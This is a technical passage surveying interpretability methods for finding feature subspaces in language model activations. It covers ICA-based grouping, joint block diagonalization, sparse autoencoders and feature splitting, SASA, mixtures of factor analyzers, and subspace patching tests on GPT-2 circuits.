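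In the second variant, two networks learn to predict each block from the other, while R is trained to maximize their prediction errors. This worked better than the first variant, but the final mutual information was still much higher than with splitting, and training was harder. Huang and Hahn suggest that the problem may be the optimization rather than the objective.

But this objective also has a flaw: the best prediction under squared error is an average, so the error can be at its maximum even when the blocks are dependent. In the rhombus example, the coordinates along the two diagonals share 1 bit of information, but the average of each is zero whatever the value of the other. Neither network can do better than always predicting zero, so the diagonals count as a perfect partition under this objective.

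### Finding single coordinates first

The ISA literature offers a different way to find the block sizes, which is to run ordinary ICA first and then group the coordinates that remain dependent. Jean-François Cardoso conjectured from numerical experiments that this works. Szabó and colleagues proved it under a condition on the true blocks, and call the result the ISA separation theorem.

Let u = (u₁, …, u_d) be one of the true blocks after whitening. The condition is that

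H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁² H(u₁) + … + w_d² H(u_d)

for all weights whose squares add up to 1. In words, combining the coordinates of a block never gives an entropy below the weighted average of their separate entropies. For independent variables, a theorem called the entropy power inequality guarantees this, so it always holds for combinations across blocks. If it also holds inside every block, it holds for every combination of coordinates. The squared entries in each column of a rotation add up to 1, so no rotation can bring the total of the one-dimensional entropies below its value for the unmixed coordinates. ICA minimizes this total, so we only have to sort its coordinates into blocks.

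Szabó and colleagues list three kinds of blocks that meet the condition:

- blocks with the same distribution in every direction, whatever their dimension
- two-dimensional blocks that look the same after a rotation by 90 degrees
- certain two-dimensional blocks whose coordinates depend on each other only weakly

The full range of blocks for which the theorem's conclusion holds is an open question.

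Feature groups can fail the condition. One example is the group of three features at 120 degrees, with a little noise added so that the entropies are finite. A coordinate at right angles to one of the three directions is close to zero whenever that feature is active, so its entropy is very low. The plane has three such coordinates, 60 degrees apart, and a pair of perpendicular axes can include at most one of them. Any coordinate left out is a combination of the two axes, and its entropy is below the weighted average if the noise is small enough. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so ICA may still separate such groups.

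In simulations, the approach also works well in cases the theorem doesn't cover. Szabó and Lőrincz (2006), in *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, mixed 50 two-dimensional blocks whose points traced English and Greek letters. These blocks don't meet the known conditions, but with 30,000 samples the average error was 0.58%, on a scale where 0% is perfect and 100% is the worst possible. On three blocks with the same distribution in every direction, which do meet the condition, the error was 3.4% in 330 dimensions.

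In both tests, the algorithm received the correct block sizes. To group the coordinates, it swapped two coordinates from different blocks whenever this reduced the dependence between blocks, and it stopped when no swap helped. Szabó and colleagues found this sufficient in many cases, but they note that it's easy to construct examples where it fails and only a search that takes more computation finds the right grouping.

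In 2007, Szabó and Lőrincz grouped ICA coordinates into subspaces without being given the subspace sizes. They applied cos(y) and cos(2y) to every coordinate y and measured the correlations between the results. These correlations can reveal dependence that ordinary correlation misses. They connected two coordinates if their score from these correlations was above a threshold, and treated each connected set as a block. With 20,000 samples in 18 or 20 dimensions, the average error was between 0.5% and 0.75%.

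They also measured how much the threshold could vary without worsening the result. The highest value that gave the best result was about five times the lowest on one dataset, but only twice the lowest on blocks shaped like letters. Those blocks were truly independent. If the blocks depend on each other weakly, as they probably do in a language model, one strong link between two coordinates is enough to join two whole blocks, and a chain of such links could join everything. Szabó and colleagues recommend hierarchical or tree-structured clustering as more robust than a plain threshold.

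This approach is worth testing on language models. It works on whitened data, so it doesn't require the subspaces to be orthogonal in the model's own coordinates. Liu and Han have already run the first step, ICA, on GPT-2 Small, although in most layers it converged only after they divided each activation by its length. The second step, grouping the coordinates, would need 294,528 pairwise comparisons, each involving only two numbers per activation, whereas NDM must estimate mutual information between blocks of 32 dimensions or more. Huang and Hahn compared NDM with the original coordinates, a random rotation, PCA and clusters of sparse autoencoder features, but not with ICA followed by grouping.

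### Joint block diagonalization

Another older method reads the block sizes from a set of matrices. Whiten the activations, and for every pair of coordinates i and j, compute

Q_ij = E[h_i h_j h hᵀ] − G_ij

where G_ij is the value that the first term would have if the data were Gaussian. The entries of these matrices are fourth-order cumulants, which vanish unless all four coordinates involved belong to the same block. If we rotate the data to the true subspaces, every matrix Q_ij therefore becomes block-diagonal, with nonzero entries only in square blocks along the diagonal. Joint block diagonalization is the search for one rotation that does this to all the matrices at once.

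Theis's algorithm first looks for the rotation that makes the matrices as close to diagonal as possible. They usually can't become completely diagonal, because coordinates in the same block still depend on each other. The remaining off-diagonal entries show which coordinates belong together. The algorithm averages the matrices, sets small entries to zero and reorders the rows and columns so that the nonzero entries form blocks, which gives the number of blocks and their sizes.

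He tested this on 100 artificial 40-by-40 matrices, built from ten blocks of one to six dimensions, with added noise about a third as strong as the signal. The algorithm found all ten block sizes. Apart from the noise, these matrices were block-diagonal by construction. When the algorithm had to estimate the matrices from 10,000 samples in ten dimensions, it split one of the five blocks in two, as described earlier.

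Theis proved that a correct block-diagonal solution, once its blocks are as diagonal as possible, is a local optimum of the first step. But he didn't rule out other local optima, so the algorithm could converge to a wrong one.

The number of matrices is also a problem for large models. GPT-2 Small would have 295,296 of them, each with 589,824 entries, which would take about 700 gigabytes to store. Theis notes that as few matrices as there are dimensions can be enough. For GPT-2 Small, that means 768 matrices, which would take less than 2 gigabytes.

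### Computing cost

With the largest search, NDM took about two hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU to learn a partition for one site in GPT-2 Small. A site is a point in the network where one can record activations, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, it took about eight hours per site.

Most of the arithmetic probably goes into rotating the candidates. In GPT-2 Small, multiplying 409,600 activations by a 768 × 768 matrix takes about 240 billion multiplications per step, while computing their distances to the 128 activations in the batch takes about 40 billion. The number of multiplications in a rotation grows with the square of the dimension. Qwen2.5-1.5B has twice as many dimensions as GPT-2 Small, and training ran for about the same number of steps, around 80,000, so we would expect it to take four times as long, and it did. By the same scaling,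 a model with 8,192 dimensions would need about 230 hours per site, assuming that it needed no more steps or candidates.

Analyzing a whole model multiplies these figures. If we partition the residual stream twice per layer, after the attention heads and at the end of the layer, GPT-2 Small has 24 sites and would take about 48 hours. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 sites and would take about 450 hours. Huang and Hahn partitioned four sites in GPT-2 and one in each of the larger models. The search for good settings in GPT-2 alone involved 96 training runs.

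Shafran and colleagues criticize earlier subspace methods, including NDM, for being tied to particular concepts or tasks or for lacking a shared, scalable representation of local geometry. NDM isn't tied to a concept or task, so only the second complaint can apply to it. Huang and Hahn expect more computing power to produce better partitions, but they don't know whether a fixed amount of it is better used to search more candidates at each step or to train for more steps.

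## Starting from sparse features or local clusters

NDM and independent subspace analysis assign every dimension of the activation space to exactly one block. Other methods start from smaller pieces, either single directions or local clusters of activations, and group those that belong together. The pieces don't have to be independent, and there can be many more of them than there are dimensions.

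### Many subspaces, few of them active

In an orthogonal partition, the dimensions of the blocks add up to d, and every block carries part of every activation. For GPT-2 Small, NDM found about a dozen large blocks per layer. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the idea of many nearly orthogonal subspaces that Engels and colleagues proposed. They write an activation as

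h = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + … + V_F z_F + ξ

The columns of Vᵢ are an orthonormal basis of subspace i, zᵢ contains the coordinates in that subspace, and ξ is noise. At most s of the F subspaces are active on any input, and the rest have zᵢ = 0. Unit vectors from two different subspaces can have an inner product of at most μ. Because the subspaces only have to be nearly orthogonal, their dimensions can add up to far more than d.

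Here, sparsity and low overlap take the place of independence. If we already know the subspaces, an algorithm called block orthogonal matching pursuit finds the active ones exactly from a noiseless activation, provided that

s < ½(1 + 1/μ)

This condition is strict. With 20 active subspaces, μ must be below 1/39, or about 0.026. But among any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, at least two have an inner product above 0.032. So 4,096 subspaces, the number Dalili and Mahdavi use for GPT-2, can't meet the condition with 20 active at once. Recovery may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

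### Why sparse autoencoders split features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of m directions, d₁ to d_m, where m is usually much larger than d. An encoder computes a coefficient for every direction, and a decoder adds up the directions:

a = ReLU(Eh + b),  ĥ = a₁d₁ + … + a_m d_m

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + … + a_m)

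The directions have length 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest coefficients instead of using a penalty. Researchers call each direction, together with its coefficient, a latent.

SAEs suit feature groups like those in the toy models. An SAE can reconstruct a group of 20 features using 20 latents, one active at a time, and the directions of those latents together span the group's subspace. But the SAE doesn't identify which latents form the group.

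It works less well for a feature that is truly multidimensional. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Four directions (right, left, up and down) can reconstruct all seven days exactly, but most days need two of them, and each day's coefficients add up to 1.27 on average. A dictionary with one direction per day is equally exact, but its coefficients add up to only 1 for each day, so it has a lower penalty. Engels and colleagues make this argument for irreducible two-dimensional features in general, and conclude that an SAE is likely to learn many directions for each of them.

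Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the penalty favours extra directions even when the dictionary already contains a perfect basis. They assume that a feature is spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in dᵢ dimensions, and they allow negative coefficients. The penalty shrinks each coefficient larger than λ by λ, so the reconstruction falls short by λ in those coordinates. If all the coordinates are positive and larger than λ, the missing part of the activation has an inner product of λ√dᵢ with the diagonal direction (1, …, 1)/√dᵢ. When this direction is added to the dictionary, raising its coefficient slightly from zero therefore reduces the error (half the squared distance in their version) at a rate of λ√dᵢ, while the penalty rises at a rate of only λ. The loss falls even though the dictionary spans the same subspace as before.

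The same is true of any other direction in the subspace that isn't already in the basis, as long as λ is below t/√dᵢ. The proof doesn't cover TopK, which has no such penalty.

A limit on the number of active latents can also cause splitting. If at most k directions may be active for a feature of dimension dᵢ, and k is less than dᵢ, then reconstructing it to within an error ε takes at least

C (t/ε)^((dᵢ − k)/k)

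directions, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a six-dimensional feature with one active direction, reducing the error tenfold multiplies this bound by 100,000. With three active directions the bound grows only tenfold, and with six, a basis of six directions is enough.

The bound assumes that the feature's values fill a patch of the sphere. Seven separate days don't fill one, and neither do the lines of a feature group, so a fixed number of directions is always enough for them. The bound is therefore a concern for continuous features, such as colour, but not for groups as Huang and Hahn define them.

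In synthetic data with known subspaces, Dalili and Mahdavi counted how many latents of a TopK autoencoder were needed to account for 90% of the autoencoder's contribution to a feature's subspace. When they reduced the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features rose from 32 to 647. The count for four-dimensional features stayed near 8.

### When an autoencoder captures a whole shape

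In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes for a feature whose values form a shape such as a circle. An SAE captures the shape if every point on it can be reconstructed from a small, fixed set of latents no larger than the subspace's dimension. The SAE shatters the shape if different latents cover different regions and rarely fire together. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many redundant latents overlap and no small set can reconstruct the whole shape.

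Capture is provably possible if the dictionary contains a basis for the shape's subspace and its directions overlap little enough. The proof uses an ideal procedure for choosing the coefficients, but a real SAE has to compute them with one matrix and a ReLU.

One experiment used 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, placed in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. TopK autoencoders with 512 latents were trained on sparse sums of these shapes, and captured them best with about four active latents. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted. This number is hard to choose without knowing the dimensions of the true subspaces, and no single choice suits features of very different dimensions.

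They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 to 256 active latents, and analyzed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the five compactly captured known shapes, such as those for colours and temperatures. As they added latents one by one, the reconstruction of a shape kept improving well after the number of latents passed the dimension of its subspace. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. The geometry of the years was present only in the joint activity of many latents.

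### Clustering the latents

Engels and colleagues recover multidimensional features by putting the pieces back together. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions. Link the pairs above a threshold T, and treat each connected set as a cluster. (They also use spectral clustering, another way of dividing up a similarity graph.)
2. Run the SAE on many activations and set every latent outside the cluster to zero. The decoder then rebuilds only the cluster's part of each activation. Discard activations on which no latent in the cluster is active.
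3. Apply PCA to these partial reconstructions to find the main directions of the subspace they span.
4. Look for shapes in the leading components, or compute the separability and mixture indices.

The days of the week show why linking can work. If an SAE has one direction for each day, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62, while days on opposite sides of the circle have a cosine of −0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, each day links only to its two neighbours, but the links form a ring, so all seven days end up in one cluster.

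In layer 7 of GPT-2, the first principal component of the weekday cluster measured intensity, and the circle appeared in the second and third, so looking only at the first two would have missed it. Engels and colleagues therefore test up to four planes per cluster, using components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, and average the scores.

They compute the separability index S by trying a range of rotations of each plane, and the mixture index M by searching for the fullest band with gradient descent, with ε set to 0.1. They rank the clusters by S(1 − M), which is highest for those that look least reducible. Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

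The tests narrow the search considerably, but the exact ranking depends on how the two indices are combined. Under another reasonable rule, months fell to 105th. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. Other features may have more than two dimensions, which tests on planes can miss, or the clustering may have failed to assemble them.

**Problems with cosine similarity.** Clustering by cosine similarity relies on the parts of one feature pointing in similar directions. In the toy feature group with three directions 120 degrees apart, every pair has a cosine of −0.5, so the method would never link them. It suits a circle represented by many closely spaced directions better than a small group of mutually exclusive features.

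Low similarity between clusters also doesn't guarantee that they span separate subspaces, although Engels and colleagues describe the subspaces as approximately orthogonal by construction. Suppose two directions lie in a vertical plane, one 5 degrees above the horizontal and the other 5 degrees below, and a third direction points straight up in the same plane. The third has a cosine of only ±0.09 with the other two, so it would form its own cluster, but it lies in the plane they span. Running PCA on the reconstructions helps because the first cluster's activations vary little in the vertical direction.

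**Using co-activation instead.** Bhalla and colleagues propose grouping latents by when they fire. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ bᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over pairs of latents, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after accounting for all the others. The bᵢ terms account for how often each latent fires. Links are positive when a fixed set of latents captures a feature, because those latents fire together, and negative when each latent covers its own region, because the latents then exclude each other. Strong links of either sign therefore suggest that the latents belong to the same group.

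A feature group should produce negative links, but they are hard to detect for rare features. Two independent latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens would fire together about once in a million tokens. If a pair with those firing rates never fires together, it would take several million tokens to tell whether that reflects a negative link or chance.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents for colours, days and temperatures. Ising links and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires when another does) separated the three concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity failed to separate them. This test used only three latents per concept. The full procedure also recovered colours, temperatures and political bias as separate groups in a Llama autoencoder. It found another group that nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement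 error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still consider grouping latents a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one concept.

**From clusters to a partition.** A cluster gives the subspace of a whole group if it contains all the group's latents and no others. But the clusters' subspaces don't partition the activation space, because they can overlap and there are too many of them (1,000 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions).

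Huang and Hahn adapted the clustering method to produce an orthogonal partition of GPT-2 for comparison with NDM. They used the block sizes NDM had found, so the comparison doesn't show whether clustering could have found the sizes itself. On their intervention tests, the cluster-based partition scored 0.56 and NDM scored 0.71.

### Making the directions nearly orthogonal

To reduce overlap between dictionary directions, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalized the squared inner products between decoder directions during training. They fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents, inserted it after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and then fine-tuned the language model on mathematical problems with the SAE in place.

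The directions overlapped the most without the penalty, so ordinary training didn't make them as orthogonal as they could be. The penalty didn't significantly change accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. To test whether it made the latents easier to change separately, Miller and colleagues took word problems about a man with one of 12 first names and swapped the latent for his name with the latent for another name. The model wrote the new name 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without it.

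The results for weaker penalties were less consistent. A good swap should change the name and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The share of the original text preserved in order was 76.3% with no penalty and 77.3% with the strongest, but only 74.6% and 73.0% with the two intermediate penalties.

There is also a limit to how orthogonal such a dictionary can be. With m directions in d dimensions, the squared cosines between one direction and all the others add up to at least m/d − 1 on average. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, that is about 27. Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the unwanted effects of an intervention. The bound grows with this sum, so it is fairly loose even for the most orthogonal dictionary possible.

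This method treats features as single directions and doesn't return the subspaces of groups. It could make those subspaces harder to find, because the penalty applies to every pair of directions, including pairs in the same group. This weakens the similarities that cosine clustering relies on. It would make more sense to penalize overlap between groups but not within them. The experiment also changed the language model, so it doesn't show how orthogonal the original model's features were.

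### Learning the subspaces directly

Dalili and Mahdavi make the subspace the basic unit of the autoencoder. Their Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) has K blocks of r directions each. The encoder computes r coordinates for every block:

p_k = E_k h

A gate keeps the s blocks with the longest coordinate vectors p_k and sets the others to zero. The decoder then adds up the contributions D_k p_k of the remaining blocks. Coordinates can be negative, and a block counts once toward the limit of s however many of its coordinates are used, so there is no reason to give each day of the week its own direction.

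To discourage blocks from using more dimensions than they need, the loss has an extra term:

average ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_k ‖D_k E_k‖_*

The matrix D_k E_k maps an activation to the block's contribution. Its nuclear norm, ‖D_k E_k‖_*, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the block passes on each direction. Reducing this sum pushes weak directions towards zero, so a block of six directions could settle on a two-dimensional subspace. (A further term trains coordinates that have stopped being active.)

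**The recovery guarantee.** Suppose activations contain only one feature and no noise, and are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in the feature's subspace. If each block has at least dᵢ directions, only one block is active at a time, and λ is between 0 and t²/dᵢ, then every solution with the lowest possible loss sends essentially all activations to the same block, which spans exactly the feature's subspace.

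The nuclear norm prevents splitting. If two blocks each handled half of the sphere, each would still need all dᵢ directions to reconstruct its half, so the total penalty would double with no reduction in error.

This shows that the objective doesn't favour splitting, but PCA would also find the subspace under these conditions, since there is only one feature and no noise. Dalili and Mahdavi use the leading principal directions in a separate theorem on how many samples are needed to estimate the subspace. The guarantee doesn't cover the difficult part of the real problem, which is separating several features that are active at once. Dalili and Mahdavi say that covering this case would require proving that the gate chooses the right blocks.

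The objective may also merge features that an independence method would separate. Suppose two independent features are often active together and both fit into one block. Merging them frees one of the s places in the gate. If their subspaces are orthogonal, merging also leaves the total nuclear norm penalty unchanged.

**Results on language models.** Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, using 4,096 blocks of six directions each, with 20 blocks active on each token. They compared it with three kinds of ordinary SAE that had the same total number of directions and about the same number of active coefficients.

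| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption occurs when the main latents for a property, such as a word starting with a certain letter, do not activate on some inputs that have it because other latents already represent it. The concept families are sets such as weekdays, colours and countries. To test member prediction, the researchers chose the one SASA block, or up to six ordinary latents, that best detected a family. They then trained a classifier to predict which member was present from the coordinates of that block or those latents.

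Much of the improvement on families comes from the width of the blocks. With blocks of two directions instead of six, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. Mean absorption of first letters rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, so most of the advantage on first letters must come from something else, possibly the training setup, because SASA received normalized activations and the ordinary SAEs did not.

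In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, one SASA block contained all the months in a ring, in calendar order. However, Dalili and Mahdavi selected eight blocks for their response to month names, and the top two accounted for only 67% of the set's total activity, so splitting had decreased but not disappeared. In GPT-2, a single block responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, whereas Engels and colleagues had found separate clusters for days, months and years. The two methods can therefore group the same concepts differently, and neither result is clearly wrong.

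SASA returns subspaces directly, but only small ones. In GPT-2, it has to split any group that needs more than six dimensions across several blocks, whereas NDM's smallest blocks have 32 dimensions. A SASA block could hold the days of the week but probably not the identity of the previous word. The nuclear norm also isn't a reliable way to find the true dimension. In synthetic data, it only lowered the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2.

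Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that learning a subspace can take less data than learning many separate directions. Needing less data would be valuable because running Mistral 7B to collect the activations takes about 25 times as long as training SASA on them. But their formulas don't show an advantage in low dimensions. For a circle in GPT-2's activation space, about 530,000 activations are enough to guarantee recovering the subspace with 10% error and 95% confidence. Sixteen directions can cover the same circle, and the formula requires only 86 activations in total for every direction to appear at least once. These numbers aren't directly comparable, since the first is sufficient and the second is necessary, but the formulas suggest a saving only as the dimension grows.

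### Local clusters

SAEs and SASA use the same directions or subspaces everywhere in the activation space. Shafran and colleagues instead let the directions of variation depend on where an activation lies. Their model, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), divides the activations among K regions. Within region k,

h = μ_k + W_k z + noise

The centroid μ_k is the centre of the region, and the R columns of W_k are the directions in which activations vary around it. The coordinates z follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The noise is also Gaussian and is independent across the model's original coordinates, so rotating the activations before fitting could change the result.

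Rotating the columns of W_k among themselves doesn't change the distribution of h, so the data can determine the subspace they span but not the individual columns. ISA has the same ambiguity within each block.

Shafran and colleagues first ran K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on 4 million activations and used the cluster centres as initial centroids. They then adjusted the centroids, directions, noise and region frequencies together by gradient descent on 100 million activations, to maximise the probability of the observed activations. To decompose a new activation, they use Bayes' theorem to find which region most likely produced it. For two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, they fitted models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions and 10 directions per region, making 12 models in total.

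Some regions were narrow, such as one containing uses of the word "National", whose directions separated sports leagues from historic registers and government committees. Others were broad, such as a region for film genres. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's remained broad even with 32,000 regions.

**Regions and sums of parts.** The mixture assumes that each activation belongs mainly to one region and varies around that region's centre in a few directions. This makes it awkward for describing activations that are sums of independent parts. If an activation were the sum of a weekday vector and a month vector, a dictionary would need 19 directions, one for each weekday and one for each month. A mixture would need 84 centroids, one for each combination, or it could use 7 centroids for the weekdays and learn the month subspace again in each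 region. Nothing in the model would indicate that the seven copies were the same subspace.

An MFA returns local subspaces, and a concept can extend over many regions, so an MFA doesn't generally return the subspace of a whole group. For example, Shafran and colleagues found separate regions for happiness and surprise within a larger neighbourhood of emotions, which they traced by linking nearby centroids. One could try to recover a group's subspace from the differences between these centroids, but this again requires a way to decide which regions belong together.

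**Comparison with other methods.** The main evaluation used a benchmark of tasks with four known variables: a city's continent, country and language, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The benchmark measures how accurately a method can change the model's answer by intervening on one variable. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) and Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) both use labels for the variable. DBM learns which of a fixed set of coordinates to change, while DAS learns a rotation.

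| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
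| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and DBM on five. It slightly outperformed DAS on continents but was far behind on answer positions. These results aren't fully unsupervised, because Shafran and colleagues used DBM with labels to choose which centroids and directions to change. They also fitted the mixtures on the benchmark's own training examples, which probably gave the mixtures an advantage over an SAE trained on general text.

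In a further test on Gemma, using only the centroids left the scores for continent, language and country almost unchanged, at 86, 64 and 59, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. The region an activation belongs to was thus enough to identify facts about a city, while the position of the answer depended largely on variation inside regions. A method that looked only at the local subspaces would have missed most of what identifies the continent.

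## Testing subspaces by intervention

We can check a toy model's partition against the embedding matrix, but for a language model we have to test a prediction that follows from the partition. If one subspace holds a variable, such as the previous token, then changing that variable should affect the output mainly through that subspace and hardly at all through the others. To test this, we need a way to change one variable in the input and a place in the network where we know the model uses it, but we don't need a list of the model's features.

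### Subspace patching

Huang and Hahn use subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies in one subspace. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a clean input and record the output.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, in which one variable has a different value, and save the activation at the chosen layer and token position.
3. Run it on the clean input again, up to the same layer and position. Rotate the clean and corrupted activations with R, copy block s from the corrupted activation into the clean one, rotate the result back, and let the model finish.

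If Rₛ contains the rows of R that belong to block s, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_clean + RₛᵀRₛ(h_corrupt − h_clean)

The patching effect of block s is the change in output between the two runs on the clean input.

This is the same swap as in Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), except that NDM trains R without looking at the output.

### Five tests in GPT-2 Small

The tests use two circuits that other researchers had identified in GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a set of components that carry out a task together, along with the information they pass to each other.

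In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The information moves in three stages:

- By the end of layer 4, attention heads have copied each name to the token after it, so the activation at "went" records that the previous token was "John".
- By the end of layer 6, the activation at the second "John" records whether the first "John" was the earlier or the later of the two names.
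- By the end of layer 8, the activation at the last token contains both this position and the name "John". Later heads use them to avoid John and copy Mary.

The other circuit, which Hanna and colleagues described in 2023, compares years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should prefer numbers above 32. By the end of layer 9, attention heads have copied the "32" to the last token.

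Huang and Hahn patch the residual stream at these points because the heads that gather the information have already run. If they changed the previous token one layer earlier, a head in layer 4 could overwrite the new value. If they changed it one layer later, heads in layer 5 would already have read the old one.

| Test | Layer | Variable | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Previous token | The two names trade places in the first clause |
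| 2 | 6 | Position of the subject (John) | Same as test 1 |
| 3 | 8 | Position of the subject | Same as test 1 |
| 4 | 8 | Name of the subject | The two names trade places throughout |
| 5 | 9 | Last two digits of the starting year | The digits become 01 |

In the first four tests, the effect is the drop in the logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. In the fifth test, the effect is the drop in the total probability of all valid years. Each effect is an average over 1,000 prompts.

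### Measuring concentration

A good partition should have one large effect and many small ones. To measure this, Huang and Hahn borrow the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For S subspaces with effects Δ₁ to Δ_S, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

If all the effects are equal, G is 0. If only one subspace has any effect, G is 1 − 1/S, which is 0.91 for 11 subspaces. Four subspaces with effects of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.5.

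A partition can get a high score without separating anything. Suppose it has one huge subspace and many tiny ones. The huge one would contain nearly all the information, so it would have the largest effect in every test. Huang and Hahn therefore also compute G after dividing each effect by the dimension of its subspace.

When Huang and Hahn cut GPT-2's original coordinates into blocks of the sizes NDM had found, the effects in test 1 were roughly proportional to block size, at 0.0022 to 0.0030 logits per dimension. G was 0.33 before dividing the effects by dimension and 0.05 after. Differences in block size alone would have given a G of about 0.28 before dividing.

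Dividing by dimension can also be misleading, because PCA can put most of the variance into a few small subspaces, which would then have a large effect per dimension regardless of the variable. So Huang and Hahn compute a third version, in which they divide each effect by the total variance in its subspace. A good partition should score well on all three versions. After looking at several sets of effects, they decided that a score above 0.6 is satisfactory.

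### One test in detail

NDM found 13 subspaces in layer 9. In test 5, patching them one at a time had the following effects:

| Subspace | Dimensions | Variance (thousands) | Drop in probability (points) | Drop per dimension | Drop per thousand of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.8 | 29.7 | 0.46 | 39.6 |
| 0 | 128 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 0.04 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 96 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
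| Each of the other nine | 32 to 96 | 0.3 to 4.8 | 0.3 to 1.2 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.1 to 2.2 |

Subspace 4 has 8% of the dimensions and about 4% of the variance, but its effect is more than five times as large as any other subspace's. The effects add up to 45 points, and subspace 4 accounts for two thirds of that. The Gini coefficients are 0.72 for the plain effects, 0.67 per dimension and 0.78 per unit of variance. This concentration is close to what we would expect if the starting year had its own subspace, although subspace 0 seems to contain some of the same information.

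### Scores on all five tests

NDM averaged 0.71 over the five tests and three versions of the coefficient. A partition built from clusters of sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.56. PCA averaged 0.38 when the smallest blocks received the directions with the most variance, and 0.32 when they received those with the least. A random rotation and the original coordinates each averaged 0.21.

| Test | NDM: plain | NDM: per dimension | NDM: per variance | Clusters: plain | Clusters: per dimension | Clusters: per variance |
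|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

NDM's best result is on the previous token. One subspace lowers the logit difference by 3.60 and the next by only 0.03, so nearly all the information that matters for this task is in one subspace.

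The method does worst in layer 8. In test 4, the plain score is 0.50, so several subspaces contain information about the subject's name. In test 3, the low score of 0.38 probably has a different cause. The most important subspace lowers the logit difference by 2.31, compared with only 0.78 for the next. But its activations nearly all point in the same direction and are very long at the marker that separates texts. This probably gives the subspace a large variance, so dividing by variance removes much of its lead.

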